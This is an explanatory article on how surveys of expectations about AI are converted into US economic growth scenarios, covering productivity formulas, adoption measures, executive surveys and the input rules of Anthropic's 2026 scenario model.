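# Translating surveys of AI-related expectations into economic growth scenarios

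## Growth scenarios and surveys of expectations

A growth scenario is a path for a country's gross domestic product (GDP) that follows from stated assumptions. In scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI), the assumptions concern how capable AI systems will become, how widely people will use them, how much time they will save and how many workers they will replace. Economists and polling firms now ask the general public, academic economists and AI company staff these same questions. But an answer such as "AI will handle six of these eight tasks by 2030" doesn't include a GDP figure. An analyst has to work out how the answer translates into GDP, and the resulting growth figure depends a good deal on how they do it.

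Two large American studies from 2026 use surveys of expectations about AI to produce growth scenarios. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, uses the expectations of US adults as inputs to a model of the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports growth forecasts collected directly from economists, AI specialists, practised forecasters and members of the public.

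### What the figures measure

GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. Real GDP is GDP with the effect of rising prices removed, and the growth rate is the percentage by which real GDP rises in a year. Karger and colleagues put the average US growth rate at 2.39 percent a year over 2021–2025.

Quarterly growth varies widely around that average. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) lists growth of 0.5 percent for the last quarter of 2025, then 2.5 and 2.2 percent for the first two quarters of 2026. The agency first estimated 3.4 percent for the third quarter and raised this to 4.3 percent in November, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). These are annualized rates, which show how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year; in the third quarter itself, GDP rose by 1.1 percent. Much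 of the revision came from a new series of software prices, so one quarter at 4.3 percent is weak evidence of a lasting change.

GDP can grow because more people work, because they have more machines and buildings to work with, or because the same people and equipment produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labor and capital, measures the last of these. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that the output of American private business outside farming rose by 2.6 percent in 2025 and its combined inputs by 1.7 percent, which left TFP growth of 0.8 percent after rounding. TFP growth averaged 1.0 percent a year over 2019–2025 and 0.6 percent over 2007–2019, but it varies widely from year to year. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, lists a rise of 3.9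 percent for 2021 and a fall of 1.1 percent for 2022. With swings this large, an AI effect of a few tenths of a percentage point could go undetected for years.

Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, usually grows faster than total factor productivity (TFP) because it also rises when workers get more equipment or better training. It grew by 2.2 percent in 2025. Estimates of AI's effect on the two measures are not directly comparable. Karger and colleagues cite separate OECD estimates of the annual gain, which are 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points for TFP and 0.4 to 1.3 points for labor productivity.

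The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the model of Korinek and colleagues, puts it at about 60 percent. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* gives a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026. The two figures probably use different definitions, and the 60 percent is a textbook convention. The choice of figure matters a little for growth estimates. If AI cuts the cost of all human work by 5 percent, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 3 percent at a labor share of 60 percent and by about 2.7 percent at 53 percent.

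The labor force participation rate is the fraction of adults who work or are looking for work. It was 61.8 percent in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. The unemployment rate alone can mislead. It fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent that month even though employers shed 6,000 jobs, because the labor force shrank by 178,000 people. A worker who loses a job to AI and gives up looking is no longer counted as unemployed but still lowers participation. Retirements also lower participation, so a fall in the rate doesn't prove displacement.

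### A higher level and a faster rate

Most models measure AI's effect against the path the economy would take without AI. A level effect, which is easy to mistake for a growth rate, is the percentage by which GDP exceeds that path at a given date.

Suppose GDP starts at 100 and would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, reaching 110.4 after five years. If AI makes GDP 8 percent higher by then, it reaches 119.2, which requires growth of about 3.6 percent a year, or 1.6 percentage points more than without AI. If the gain from AI stays at 8 percent in the sixth year, growth falls back to 2 percent. For the extra growth to continue, AI has to spread to more work or save more each time someone uses it.

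Karger and colleagues cite a projection from the Wharton Budget Model in which AI raises GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and by 3.7 percent by 2075. This adds about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth over the first ten years and about 0.05 over the next forty.

Dividing the GDP gap by the number of years gives only the average extra growth, and much of the gap may open late. In the middle of the three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, GDP at the start of 2030 is 8.3 percent above the no-AI path. Spread evenly over the six years from the model's base date, that gap amounts to about 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. In the model, however, extra growth in 2029, the final year, is 3.4 points because AI's reach and use are both still rising.

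Some mechanisms would change the growth rate itself, unlike a one-time saving on office work. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, finds that full automation of production would raise the growth rate dramatically, because machines could then keep making more machines without human workers.

Doubling times make growth rates easier to interpret. An economy growing at a rate g per year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

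| Growth per year | Years to double | GDP after ten years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 | 128 |
| 4% | 18 | 148 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 405 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 |

Growth of 4 percent is familiar: the United States averaged 4.06 percent from 1951 to 1973. At that pace an economy needs about three and a half years to grow by 15 percent. (Anthropic gives a doubling time of 4.5 years for its "15 percent" scenario; the unrounded figure is 15.4 percent, and the model compounds it continuously.)

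No agreed thresholds separate "mild", "substantial" and "extreme" growth. Karger and colleagues use "substantial" for shifts that include growth of around 4 percent by mid-century, while Korinek and colleagues use it for a scenario with growth of 5.4 percent in 2030. Two people can agree that AI's effect will be substantial but have in mind annual growth rates that differ by more than a percentage point. Growth rates and dates are therefore a safer guide than these labels.

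### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario traces what would follow if certain assumptions held. It need not carry a probability, and Korinek and colleagues attach none to their modest, substantial and extreme cases, which they say "are not predictions". Korinek (2023) had already made the case for this approach in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, comparing it to an investor's portfolio and arguing that a plan that fits only one future is risky when leading experts disagree so starkly about AI. Ye and Benzell (2024), in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, hold that scenario analysis is worth doing even when nobody knows how likely each scenario is.

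Scenarios are harder to test than forecasts. A forecast of 3 percent growth can turn out wrong, and others can check a forecaster's record. Some economists who reviewed the Anthropic model thought its extreme scenario was really a thought experiment, and others thought its modest scenario already understated what the data show. Neither criticism refutes a scenario, because Korinek and colleagues never claimed that either scenario would happen.

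An unconditional forecast reflects everything the forecaster believes, including the chance that AI disappoints and the chance of a war or a recession, while a conditional forecast assumes a stated course of AI progress. Karger and colleagues collected both kinds. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked respondents to forecast growth under each and estimate how probable each was. Their descriptions cover only what AI systems can do, leaving respondents to judge adoption and growth themselves. A scenario in the Anthropic model also specifies adoption and the resulting GDP.

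A forecaster's unconditional expectation for growth is the average of their expectations under each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. Suppose a forecaster expects average growth of 2 percent if AI progress is slow, 2.5 percent if it is moderate and 4 percent if it is rapid, and gives these scenarios probabilities of 40, 45 and 15 percent. Their unconditional expectation is then 0.40 × 2 + 0.45 × 2.5 + 0.15 × 4, or about 2.5 percent. Reporting 4 percent as their prediction would be misleading, because they see an 85 percent chance that progress will be slow or moderate. Medians generally cannot be combined in this way.

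A world with rapid AI progress probably differs from a world with slow progress in other ways too, as Karger and colleagues point out about their own comparison. The difference between two conditional forecasts therefore does not isolate the effect of AI.

### Median, mean and percentile

Suppose eleven people forecast annual growth of 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3, 3, 5 and 30 percent. The median is the middle answer, 2.5 percent. The mean is the sum divided by eleven, or 5 percent, which is as high as the second-highest answer. The 30 percent forecast accounts for most of the difference between the mean and the median. If it were 8 percent instead, the mean would fall to 3 percent and the median would stay the same.

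Percentiles mark other positions in the ordered answers. About a tenth of the answers fall below the 10th percentile, which is 1.5 percent here. The 90th percentile is 5 percent, so even reporting that value would not show that one person answered 30 percent.

Researchers report two different kinds of percentiles in similar-looking tables. The 25th and 75th percentiles that Korinek and colleagues report from their survey show how far people differ from one another. Karger and colleagues asked each respondent for a 10th and a 90th percentile to measure that person's own uncertainty. The respondent sees a one-in-ten chance that growth will be below the first and a one-in-ten chance that it will be above the second. A group can agree closely on the median while every member is very unsure, or the reverse.

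### Three routes from a survey to a growth figure

Many surveys about AI do not produce a growth figure. Karger and colleagues mention a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI will outperform people at all tasks by 2047, but that date is compatible with a wide range of GDP levels. They also mention the Clark Center's panel of leading economists, who said whether they agreed that AI would substantially raise growth. Those answers cannot be used in a formula because "substantially" does not specify an amount.

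Researchers who do want a number have three routes.

Multiplying AI use by time saved gives an estimate of a one-time gain in productivity. The calculation requires workers' reports of how often they use AI and how much time it saves them, as well as the weight of that work in the economy.

An economic model can convert survey answers about AI's future capability, adoption, time savings and automation into paths for GDP, wages and employment, but it also needs values for its other inputs and parameters.

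Researchers can ask directly for a growth rate and a range around it, but they need respondents who can judge how a whole economy behaves.

The methods differ in who works out the effect on growth. The 10,980 adults surveyed by Korinek and colleagues did not need to know what GDP is, because the researchers converted their answers into growth figures using a model and values they chose for it. When forecasters are asked about growth directly, they do this reasoning themselves, and outsiders can see only the parts they write down.

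The survey results are also in different units, and converting them requires assuming a growth rate without AI, which no respondent supplied. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2.5 percent a year for five years, all things considered, and attributes the whole difference from growth without AI to AI. If growth without AI would be 2 percent a year, the rate in the Anthropic model, the forecast implies that AI raises GDP by about 2.5 percent by the end of the period, but if it would be 2.4 percent, the recent average, the implied increase is about 0.5 percent.

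## Estimating growth from reported AI use and time saved

The simplest way to estimate a productivity gain from survey answers is to multiply three numbers: the share of work that people do with AI, the proportion of labor AI saves on that work, and labor's share of national income. Suppose workers use AI for 5 percent of all work, measured by pay, AI cuts the labor needed for that work by 30 percent, and workers receive 60 percent of national income. The level of total factor productivity (TFP) then rises by 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.60, or 0.9 percent, but its long-run growth rate does not change.

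### Why the three numbers multiply

The formula follows from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When firms already produce at the lowest possible cost, a small saving on one activity raises economy-wide productivity by the saving multiplied by the activity's share of total spending.

Suppose an economy has costs of $100, of which $60 is wages, and $3 of those wages (5 percent) pays people to draft documents. If AI cuts the labor needed for drafting by 30 percent, the same output costs $99.10, so the economy can produce about 0.9 percent more with the same labor and capital. Firms will also buy more drafting now that it is cheaper, but when the saving is small, this adds almost nothing to the gain, because they were already buying drafting up to the point where another dollar spent on it was worth as much as one spent on anything else.

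Adding up over all tasks gives:

rise in TFP ≈ share of work done with AI × labor saved on that work × labor share

The share of work done with AI is often split into two factors. The affected share (m) is the fraction of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, that AI can affect. The diffusion share (d) is the fraction of instances of those tasks in which people use AI.

The approximation gets worse as savings grow, because spending shares change. If a hospital could write up its patient notes at no cost, it would still need as many nurses. Notes would no longer be part of its spending, so better note-writing software would bring no further gain. But if customers respond to a lower price for computer programs by ordering far more of them, programs take up a larger share of spending and further savings are worth more.

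The choice of units also matters when savings are large. A worker who finishes a task in half the time has saved 50 percent of the labor and become 100 percent more productive. The two measures diverge further as savings grow, because a saving can't exceed 100 percent but a productivity gain has no upper limit. A 5 percent saving is a productivity gain of only 5.3 percent, and many authors use the two measures interchangeably.

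Hulten's theorem also assumes that prices reflect costs, which they don't where firms have market power. It takes the amount of labor and capital as given, so if workers whom AI replaces stay out of work, GDP rises by less than TFP does. A richer model can add displacement and new capital. The formula doesn't cover new products or faster scientific research.

### From hours saved to a productivity gain

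The Real-Time Population Survey is a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use it to track the use of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request). The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) explains how they derive a productivity figure from the survey answers.

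In November 2024, researchers reminded each user of generative AI how many hours they had worked the week before, and asked how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. A third of users answered an hour or less, and a fifth answered four hours or more. On average, users had saved 5.4 percent of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including nonusers, the saving was 1.4 percent.

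The next step weights these hours by pay. People in computer and mathematical jobs used generative AI in nearly 12 percent of their work hours, against 1.3 percent in personal services, and programmers earn more per hour than hairdressers. Weighted this way, the savings come to about 1.9 percent of the wage bill. Bick and colleagues treat the saved hours as extra labor. With the capital stock unchanged, 1 percent more labor raises output by 0.57 percent, based on a labor share of 0.57, so 1.9 percent more labor raises output by about 1.1 percent.

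The same estimate can be written in the three-factor form. According to the St. Louis Fed, it implies that workers are 33 percent more productive in each hour they use generative AI, which is close to the average in several randomized experiments. For the three factors to multiply to 1.1 percent, AI has to assist with slightly less than 6 percent of work, weighted by pay.

The 33 percent figure is imprecise because respondents reported their time with AI in broad bands. The unweighted share of hours assisted could be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.4 percent, so savings of 1.4 percent of hours would mean a gain per assisted hour of anywhere from 26 to over 100 percent. The team also later revised its 2024 figures after changing the order of its questions.

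Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that the time saved rose from 2.0 percent of all work hours in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. For early 2025, they had converted savings of 1.6 percent of hours into a productivity gain of 1.3 percent, according to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. Their original 2024 estimate had a slightly lower ratio of productivity gain to time saved, and at that ratio the latest savings would raise productivity by about 1.7 percent.

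AI's contribution to growth depends on how much time savings change from one year to the next. Time savings rose by 0.36 percent of hours between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, which would add about 0.3 percentage points to that year's productivity growth. They barely changed between the first and second quarters of 2026.

### What counts as using AI

The formula uses a share of work, but most published adoption rates are shares of firms or of people, and they vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compared three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 percent of the labor force worked at a firm that had adopted some form of AI.

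Much of the spread comes from whether surveys count firms or the people who work in them. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only about 27 percent of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they are the heaviest adopters. Weighting by employment explains only part of the spread, because Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) gives an employment-weighted rate of 32 percent for the Census Bureau's survey, still far below 78 percent. The 78 percent figure comes from executives who picked from a list of technologies that included robotics and machine learning, which probably prompted more of them to say yes.

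Changes in wording also affect the results of a single survey. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, distinguishes firms that have only automated their customer service from those that need AI to make what they sell. Under the old question, about 10 percent of firms reported using AI in September 2025. The bureau then asked about use in any business function, and by December the rate was 18 percent. Among manufacturers, the reported rate rose 159 percent between the old series and the new one.

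The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that the share had reached a quarter by December 2026. Daily use among US employees rose from 8 percent in mid-2025, according to a Gallup figure cited by Allen, to 16 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

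In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, but workers used it in only 6.3 percent of all work hours, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The table applies the formula to each measure, with the same 33 percent gain and labor share of 0.57.

| Measure of use | Latest figure | Resulting productivity gain |
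|---|---|---|
| Workers whose employer uses some AI | 78% (November 2025) | 14.7% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work last week | 39.2% (Q2 2026) | 7.4% |
| Businesses that use AI | about 25% (late 2026) | 4.7% |
| Employees who use AI every day | 16% (Q3 2026) | 3.0% |
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% (Q2 2026) | 1.2% |

Only the bottom row uses the formula correctly, and weighting the hours by pay would raise its estimate somewhat. The other rows count everyone who uses AI, or whose employer does, as using it throughout the workday.

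### Whether saved hours become output

Even with the right share, the result is only a potential gain. A worker who finishes early without telling the boss may take a longer break, which benefits the worker but does not raise GDP. The St. Louis Fed thought this likely to matter in 2024, when only 5.4 percent of firms had formally adopted generative AI. Fortune (2026) described the opposite pattern, with people immediately filling the time they save with more work. That raises output only if somebody wants the additional work. If half the saved time turned into output, the current estimate of 1.7 percent would fall to about 0.85 percent.

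National statistics can't yet show how much generative AI has contributed to productivity growth. Fortune (2026) gives US productivity growth of 1.6 percent for 2023 and 2.3 percent for 2024, and calls the 1.1 percent attributed to generative AI modest by comparison. That 1.1 percent would still be more than a quarter of all productivity growth in those two years, a large share for a technology used in about 4 percent of work hours. Productivity has also risen for reasons unrelated to AI. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* mentions tighter immigration policy, which raises average productivity by removing workers from low-productivity industries such as farming and construction.

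Industry productivity figures give mixed support to the time-savings estimates. Economists at the Kansas City Fed ranked industries from lowest to highest by their contribution to the pickup in productivity since 2022. The lowest-ranked industries, which produce about 64 percent of the economy's value added, together contributed roughly zero. Nearly all of the net gain came from the remaining third or so, mainly parts of information services and business-facing professional work. Those industries use AI heavily, which fits the estimates. But office workers in most other industries use it too, and the time they report saving doesn't show up in the productivity figures.

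### What executives report and expect

Executives see sales and headcount, so they can report AI's effect on output directly, without first estimating hours saved. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. They answered unpaid, on panels run mainly by central banks, which helps exclude the impostors common in paid online surveys.

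About 89 percent of the executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment. The average reported productivity gain was 0.29 percent over the three years, or about 0.1 percent a year. Workers' answers from the same months, converted as before, imply a gain of roughly 1.6 percent, more than five times as much. Either most of the saved time did not increase sales, or one of the groups misjudged AI's effect. The two measures also differ, because the executives answered about sales per employee, which may not change for years if an employee uses the saved time to write a better report for a colleague.

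The executives expected much more over the next three years. Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 American employees. The annual rates below are calculated with steady compounding. The output figures for the two American groups combine their answers on productivity and employment.

| Expected effect of AI over three years (per year in brackets) | Productivity | Employment | Output |
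|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, four countries | +1.4% (0.46%) | −0.7% (−0.23%) | +0.8% (0.27%) |
| Executives, United States | +2.3% (0.74%) | −1.2% (−0.40%) | +1.0% (0.34%) |
| Employees, United States | +0.9% (0.30%) | +0.5% (0.17%) | +1.4% (0.47%) |

American employees expected a smaller productivity gain than American executives did but a larger increase in output, because they thought AI would add jobs at their firms. Judging which group is more optimistic about growth therefore requires their employment forecasts as well as their productivity forecasts.

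These averages depend on how Yotzov and colleagues turned categories into numbers. Executives could choose no effect, a small one (under 5 percent) or a large one (over 5 percent), in either direction. The researchers counted small effects as 2.5 percent and large ones as 7.5 percent. Twenty-five percent of firms expected a small gain and 12 percent a large one, so the large gains contribute 0.9 percentage points of the 1.4 percent average. If the expected large gains actually averaged 15 percent, the overall average would be about 2.3 percent.

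Executives can partly predict their own firms' growth. Among British and American firms, those that expected sales or employment growth 10 percentage points higher than others typically grew about 5 points more. The AI question is harder because it covers three years and requires executives to isolate the effect of AI, which later sales figures won't show separately. British executives also revised their answers within a year, raising their expected productivity gain from 1.5 to 1.9 percent and their expected job losses from 0.8 to 1.4 percent.

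Adding up firms' answers leaves out companies that don't exist yet, as well as the shops and restaurants that gain customers when AI makes other things cheaper. The total may therefore be too pessimistic as a forecast for the whole economy, particularly about job losses.

A second survey from the same months gives larger figures. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from 734 American finance executives, most of them from a quarterly survey that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The changes in revenue and employment that these executives attributed to AI imply a productivity gain of about 0.6 percent in 2025. For 2026, their answers imply a further gain of 1.6 percent at small firms and 2.4 percent at firms with 500 or more employees, with total employment falling by less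 than 0.4 percent. American executives in the Yotzov survey expected about the same productivity growth over three years as these finance executives expected for 2026 alone.

The answer scales may account for some of this. Baslandze and colleagues offered bands of 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 10 percent and more than 10 percent for a single year, and counted the top band as 15 percent. Executives in the Yotzov survey could register at most 7.5 percent over three years. The finance chiefs expected an even larger gain for 2026, about 3 percent, when they answered directly about output per worker. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue probably lags behind real improvements, as it did with computers. Alternatively, people may overrate a tool they have just paid for.

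### Ten-year estimates from the same formula

Economists also use the three-factor product to project a decade ahead, and the results range from under 1 percent to about 20. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu arrived at the low end. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the inputs. About 20 percent of US tasks are exposed to AI, firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, and AI saves 27 percent of the labor cost each time. With a labor share of 0.57:

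0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7 percent

That is a ten-year total for TFP, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowered it to 0.53 percent, arguing that the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and that AI will help less where good decisions depend on context. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used the same kind of formula and got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's initial estimate, almost entirely because their reading of the evidence led them to different inputs.

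Economists at the OECD assume that adoption changes over the decade. They take the share of firms that use AI today from surveys and extend it along an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The usual formula is d(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r is the speed of adoption, and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

Early data provide little evidence about the share of workers who will eventually use AI. According to the FRED Blog, 28.2 percent of workers had used generative AI in the past week in the third quarter of 2024, and 39.2 percent had in the second quarter of 2026. An adoption curve with a ceiling of 100 percent and one with a ceiling of 60 percent can both pass through these two points, but by 2036 the first reaches 92 percent and the second just under 60 percent. An analyst who wants a ten-year figure has to choose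 between such curves by looking at how earlier technologies spread.

The OECD team combines the adoption path with each industry's exposure to AI and the savings found in experiments, about 30 percent per task in its 2024 study. It then adds the benefit industries get from cheaper supplies from one another. It subtracts the Baumol effect, in which industries that AI helps little, such as personal care, come to account for a larger share of spending and slow average productivity growth. For the United States and Britain, the 2025 version gives 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra labor productivity growth a year, depending on the scenario. Gains in several other large economies are up to 50 percent smaller, mainly because finance and information technology make up less of their economies and they adopt AI more slowly.

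Over ten years, 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year compounds to between 4 and 14 percent. This is higher than Acemoglu's 0.7 percent partly because Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity (TFP). But the OECD's 2024 range for TFP alone, 0.25 to 0.6 points a year, still compounds to between 2.5 and 6 percent.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, reached the high end by extrapolating an experiment. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers carried out work tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, either without AI or with one of thirteen language models. Those with a model earned 81 percent more base pay per minute, mostly because they finished faster. Newer models helped more, with each year of progress cutting the time per task by about 8 percent. Merali carried this trend forward five years, to the middle of the decade, and got a productivity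 gain of 175 percent on each exposed task:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 20 percent

This is about 28 times Acemoglu's estimate. Raising the gain from 27 to 175 percent accounts for a factor of 6.5. Leaving out the share of tasks that firms will find profitable to automate accounts for another factor of 4.3, and putting Acemoglu's 23 percent back in would reduce the result to 4.6 percent. Merali leaves it out because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage, but firms also have to reorganize work, check the results and satisfy regulators.

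A gain of 175 percent is also far too large for Hulten's theorem, which holds only for small changes. The estimate therefore depends on how spending responds to lower costs, which the experiment did not test. Merali's inputs imply a productivity rise of about 8 percent if firms need all tasks in fixed proportions, however cheap some become, and about 12 percent if every task keeps its share of spending. They imply 20 percent only if firms respond strongly, ordering about 2 percent more of a task, relative to others, for each 1 percent fall in its relative cost.

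The trend may be too steep for some work and too shallow for other work. On tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But participants had only a chat window, and AI agents now carry out many such steps on their own. Merali also uses the mid-decade gain to represent the whole decade, although the same trend would give a gain of 36 percent by year ten.

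Recent survey figures fall between the two estimates' assumptions about adoption. By the second quarter of 2026, Americans were already using generative AI in 6.3 percent of their work hours, compared with the 4.6 percent of tasks that Acemoglu expected AI to affect within ten years and the 19.9 percent that Merali assumes. The comparison is rough, since using a chatbot for an hour doesn't necessarily make that hour's work cheaper. But with Acemoglu's figures for savings and the labor share, 6.3 percent gives a productivity gain of about 1 percent, above Acemoglu's upper limit for the whole decade.

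## Turning survey answers about AI into model inputs

Acemoglu and Merali each put different inputs into the same formula, and their results differed by a factor of 28. Korinek and colleagues also chose their own inputs for their three scenarios, but for a further set of runs they used the public's survey answers. Their model needs five numbers to describe AI and its effect on job searches in 2030, and they wrote a survey question for each.

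### The survey and its sponsor

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed its online panel of US adults on August 11–23, 2026, in eight daily samples of about 2,000 people. It had piloted the questionnaire three times that summer. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) later compared the results with the views of Anthropic's staff. A Korean summary of that study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that Morning Consult collected 16,395 completed questionnaires. Some people had answered more than once, and keeping only their first response left 10,980.

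Korinek and colleagues weighted the answers to match the adult population on age, gender, education, race, region and income, and they call the sample representative. But people join online panels like this one by choice, and adults who don't use the internet can't join. If panel members are more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and income, the weights won't correct for that.

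A random half of the sample answered about 2027 and the other half about 2030. The model uses only the 2030 answers. Of the roughly 5,500 people asked about 2030, 3,259 gave a usable answer to all five questions, so the published GDP figures are based on about 30 percent of the full sample.

The survey comes from the research institute of a company that sells AI and benefits when people expect AI to be powerful. Eighteen outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Ben Moll, commented on a draft of the paper. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions, but their comments led to changes in the model, which now lets the return on capital rise and lets wages in AI-exposed occupations fall behind other wages. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) cites an essay that Moll co-wrote when discussing doubts about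 the most dramatic growth figures. Korinek and colleagues published the number they assigned to every possible answer, so anyone can redo the conversion with different rules.

### Five questions and five inputs

| What the question asks | Answer choices | Median answer | Model input |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI will be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional | Already can, by 2027, by 2030, later, never, not sure | Six of eight by 2030 | Affected share (m): 0.44 |
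| For what share of the tasks AI can do people will regularly use it at work in 2030 | Five ranges, from under 10% to over 75% | 40% | Diffusion share (d): 0.40 |
| Who will do each of five tasks in 2030 | AI alone, AI with workers checking, workers with AI helping, workers alone | About half automated | Automation share (ψ): 0.47 |
| How long a task suited to today's AI takes with AI, compared with without it | Six choices, from longer to a tenth of the time or less | About a third less time | Gain per use (a): 0.44 |
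| How long a person who loses a job to AI in 2030 will need to find one in a new occupation | Eight ranges, from under a month to over three years or never | About eight months | Search discount (μ): 0.064 |

The adoption question has the simplest conversion rule. Korinek and colleagues use the middle of the range that a respondent picked, so "25–49 percent" becomes 0.37. The question and the input still differ slightly. The diffusion share is supposed to count individual contracts, and a law firm that regularly uses AI to review contracts may still review half of them without it. If that were typical, an answer of 40 percent would correspond to a diffusion share of 0.20, the value in the modest scenario.

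The automation question covers business emails, tax returns, bookkeeping, contracts and software. Each task scores 1 if AI does it alone, 0.5 if AI mostly does it and workers check it, and 0 if workers mostly do it with AI's help. The automation share is the average of these scores. It excludes tasks that workers do alone, because the input describes only work in which people use AI. A respondent who puts two tasks in the first group, two in the second and one in the third gets (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 5, or 0.6. The 0.5 score matters a lot, because the same respondent would get 0.8 if AI with a human checker counted as full automation and 0.4 if it counted as assistance.

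The search discount measures how much less effective a job search is when a worker looks outside their own group of occupations. In normal times it is 0.17, an estimate based on how often unemployed Americans switch between office work and other jobs. The question tells respondents that a job search normally takes about three months. Korinek and colleagues then scale the discount down in proportion to the respondent's answer:

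μ = 0.17 × 3 / months

An answer of "eight months" gives a discount of 0.064, and an answer of "never" gives zero. But the length of a job search in the model also depends on how many vacancies there are and how many other people are looking, so with a discount of 0.064, displaced workers may not take eight months to find work.

### From eight tasks to one share of work

The affected share takes the most guesswork. The model needs a single share of work for 2030, and the survey supplies eight dates. In the order in which respondents ranked their difficulty, the tasks are:

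1. writing routine business emails and documents
2. doing a small business's monthly bookkeeping
3. preparing a personal tax return
4. drafting and negotiating a routine commercial contract
5. building and maintaining a software product
6. designing, running and publishing a scientific study
7. running a small online business profitably with no human employees
8. making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize

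Of the respondents, 75 percent expect AI to match a professional by 2030 at the email task, 58 percent at the software task, 52 percent at the online business task and 39 percent at the Nobel-level discovery task.

Korinek and colleagues count the tasks that a respondent expects AI to manage by 2030 and divide by the number of tasks the respondent gave an answer for. They multiply the result by 0.95, because some knowledge work will still happen in person, and then by 0.62, the share of US workers in management, professional, sales and office occupations. For the median respondent:

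m = 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 ≈ 0.44

The tasks are ordered by difficulty, and the rule assumes that knowledge work is spread evenly across them. Each task that a respondent expects AI to do therefore adds 12 percent of all knowledge work to the affected share. Expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery raises the share as much as expecting it to write routine emails, though offices spend far more hours on emails. The list has no separate task for teaching a class or managing a sales team.

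The rule also gives odd results for some answers. Someone who answers "by 2030" for four tasks and "not sure" for the other four gets 4/4, the same score as someone who expects AI to do all eight. Someone who expects AI to manage only the emails gets 0.07, but the affected share in the model is already 0.14 in mid-2026, so it would have to fall by half. The dates also don't quite match, because the model's figures describe the start of 2030 and many people probably take "by 2030" to include the rest of that year.

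Across the 3,259 respondents, the median outcome in the model is GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, with growth of 5.3 percent in 2030. Entering the five median answers together instead puts GDP about 10 percent above that path, the same figure as on Anthropic's companion page. Assuming full employment raises it to about 11 percent. To show how much the rule matters, the comparisons that follow use this simpler full-employment version and change one input at a time.

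Suppose the rule left out the Nobel-level discovery because almost nobody does this for a living. A respondent who said yes to the six easiest tasks would then score six out of seven, which would raise the affected share from 0.44 to 0.51 and the GDP gain from 11 to about 13 percent.
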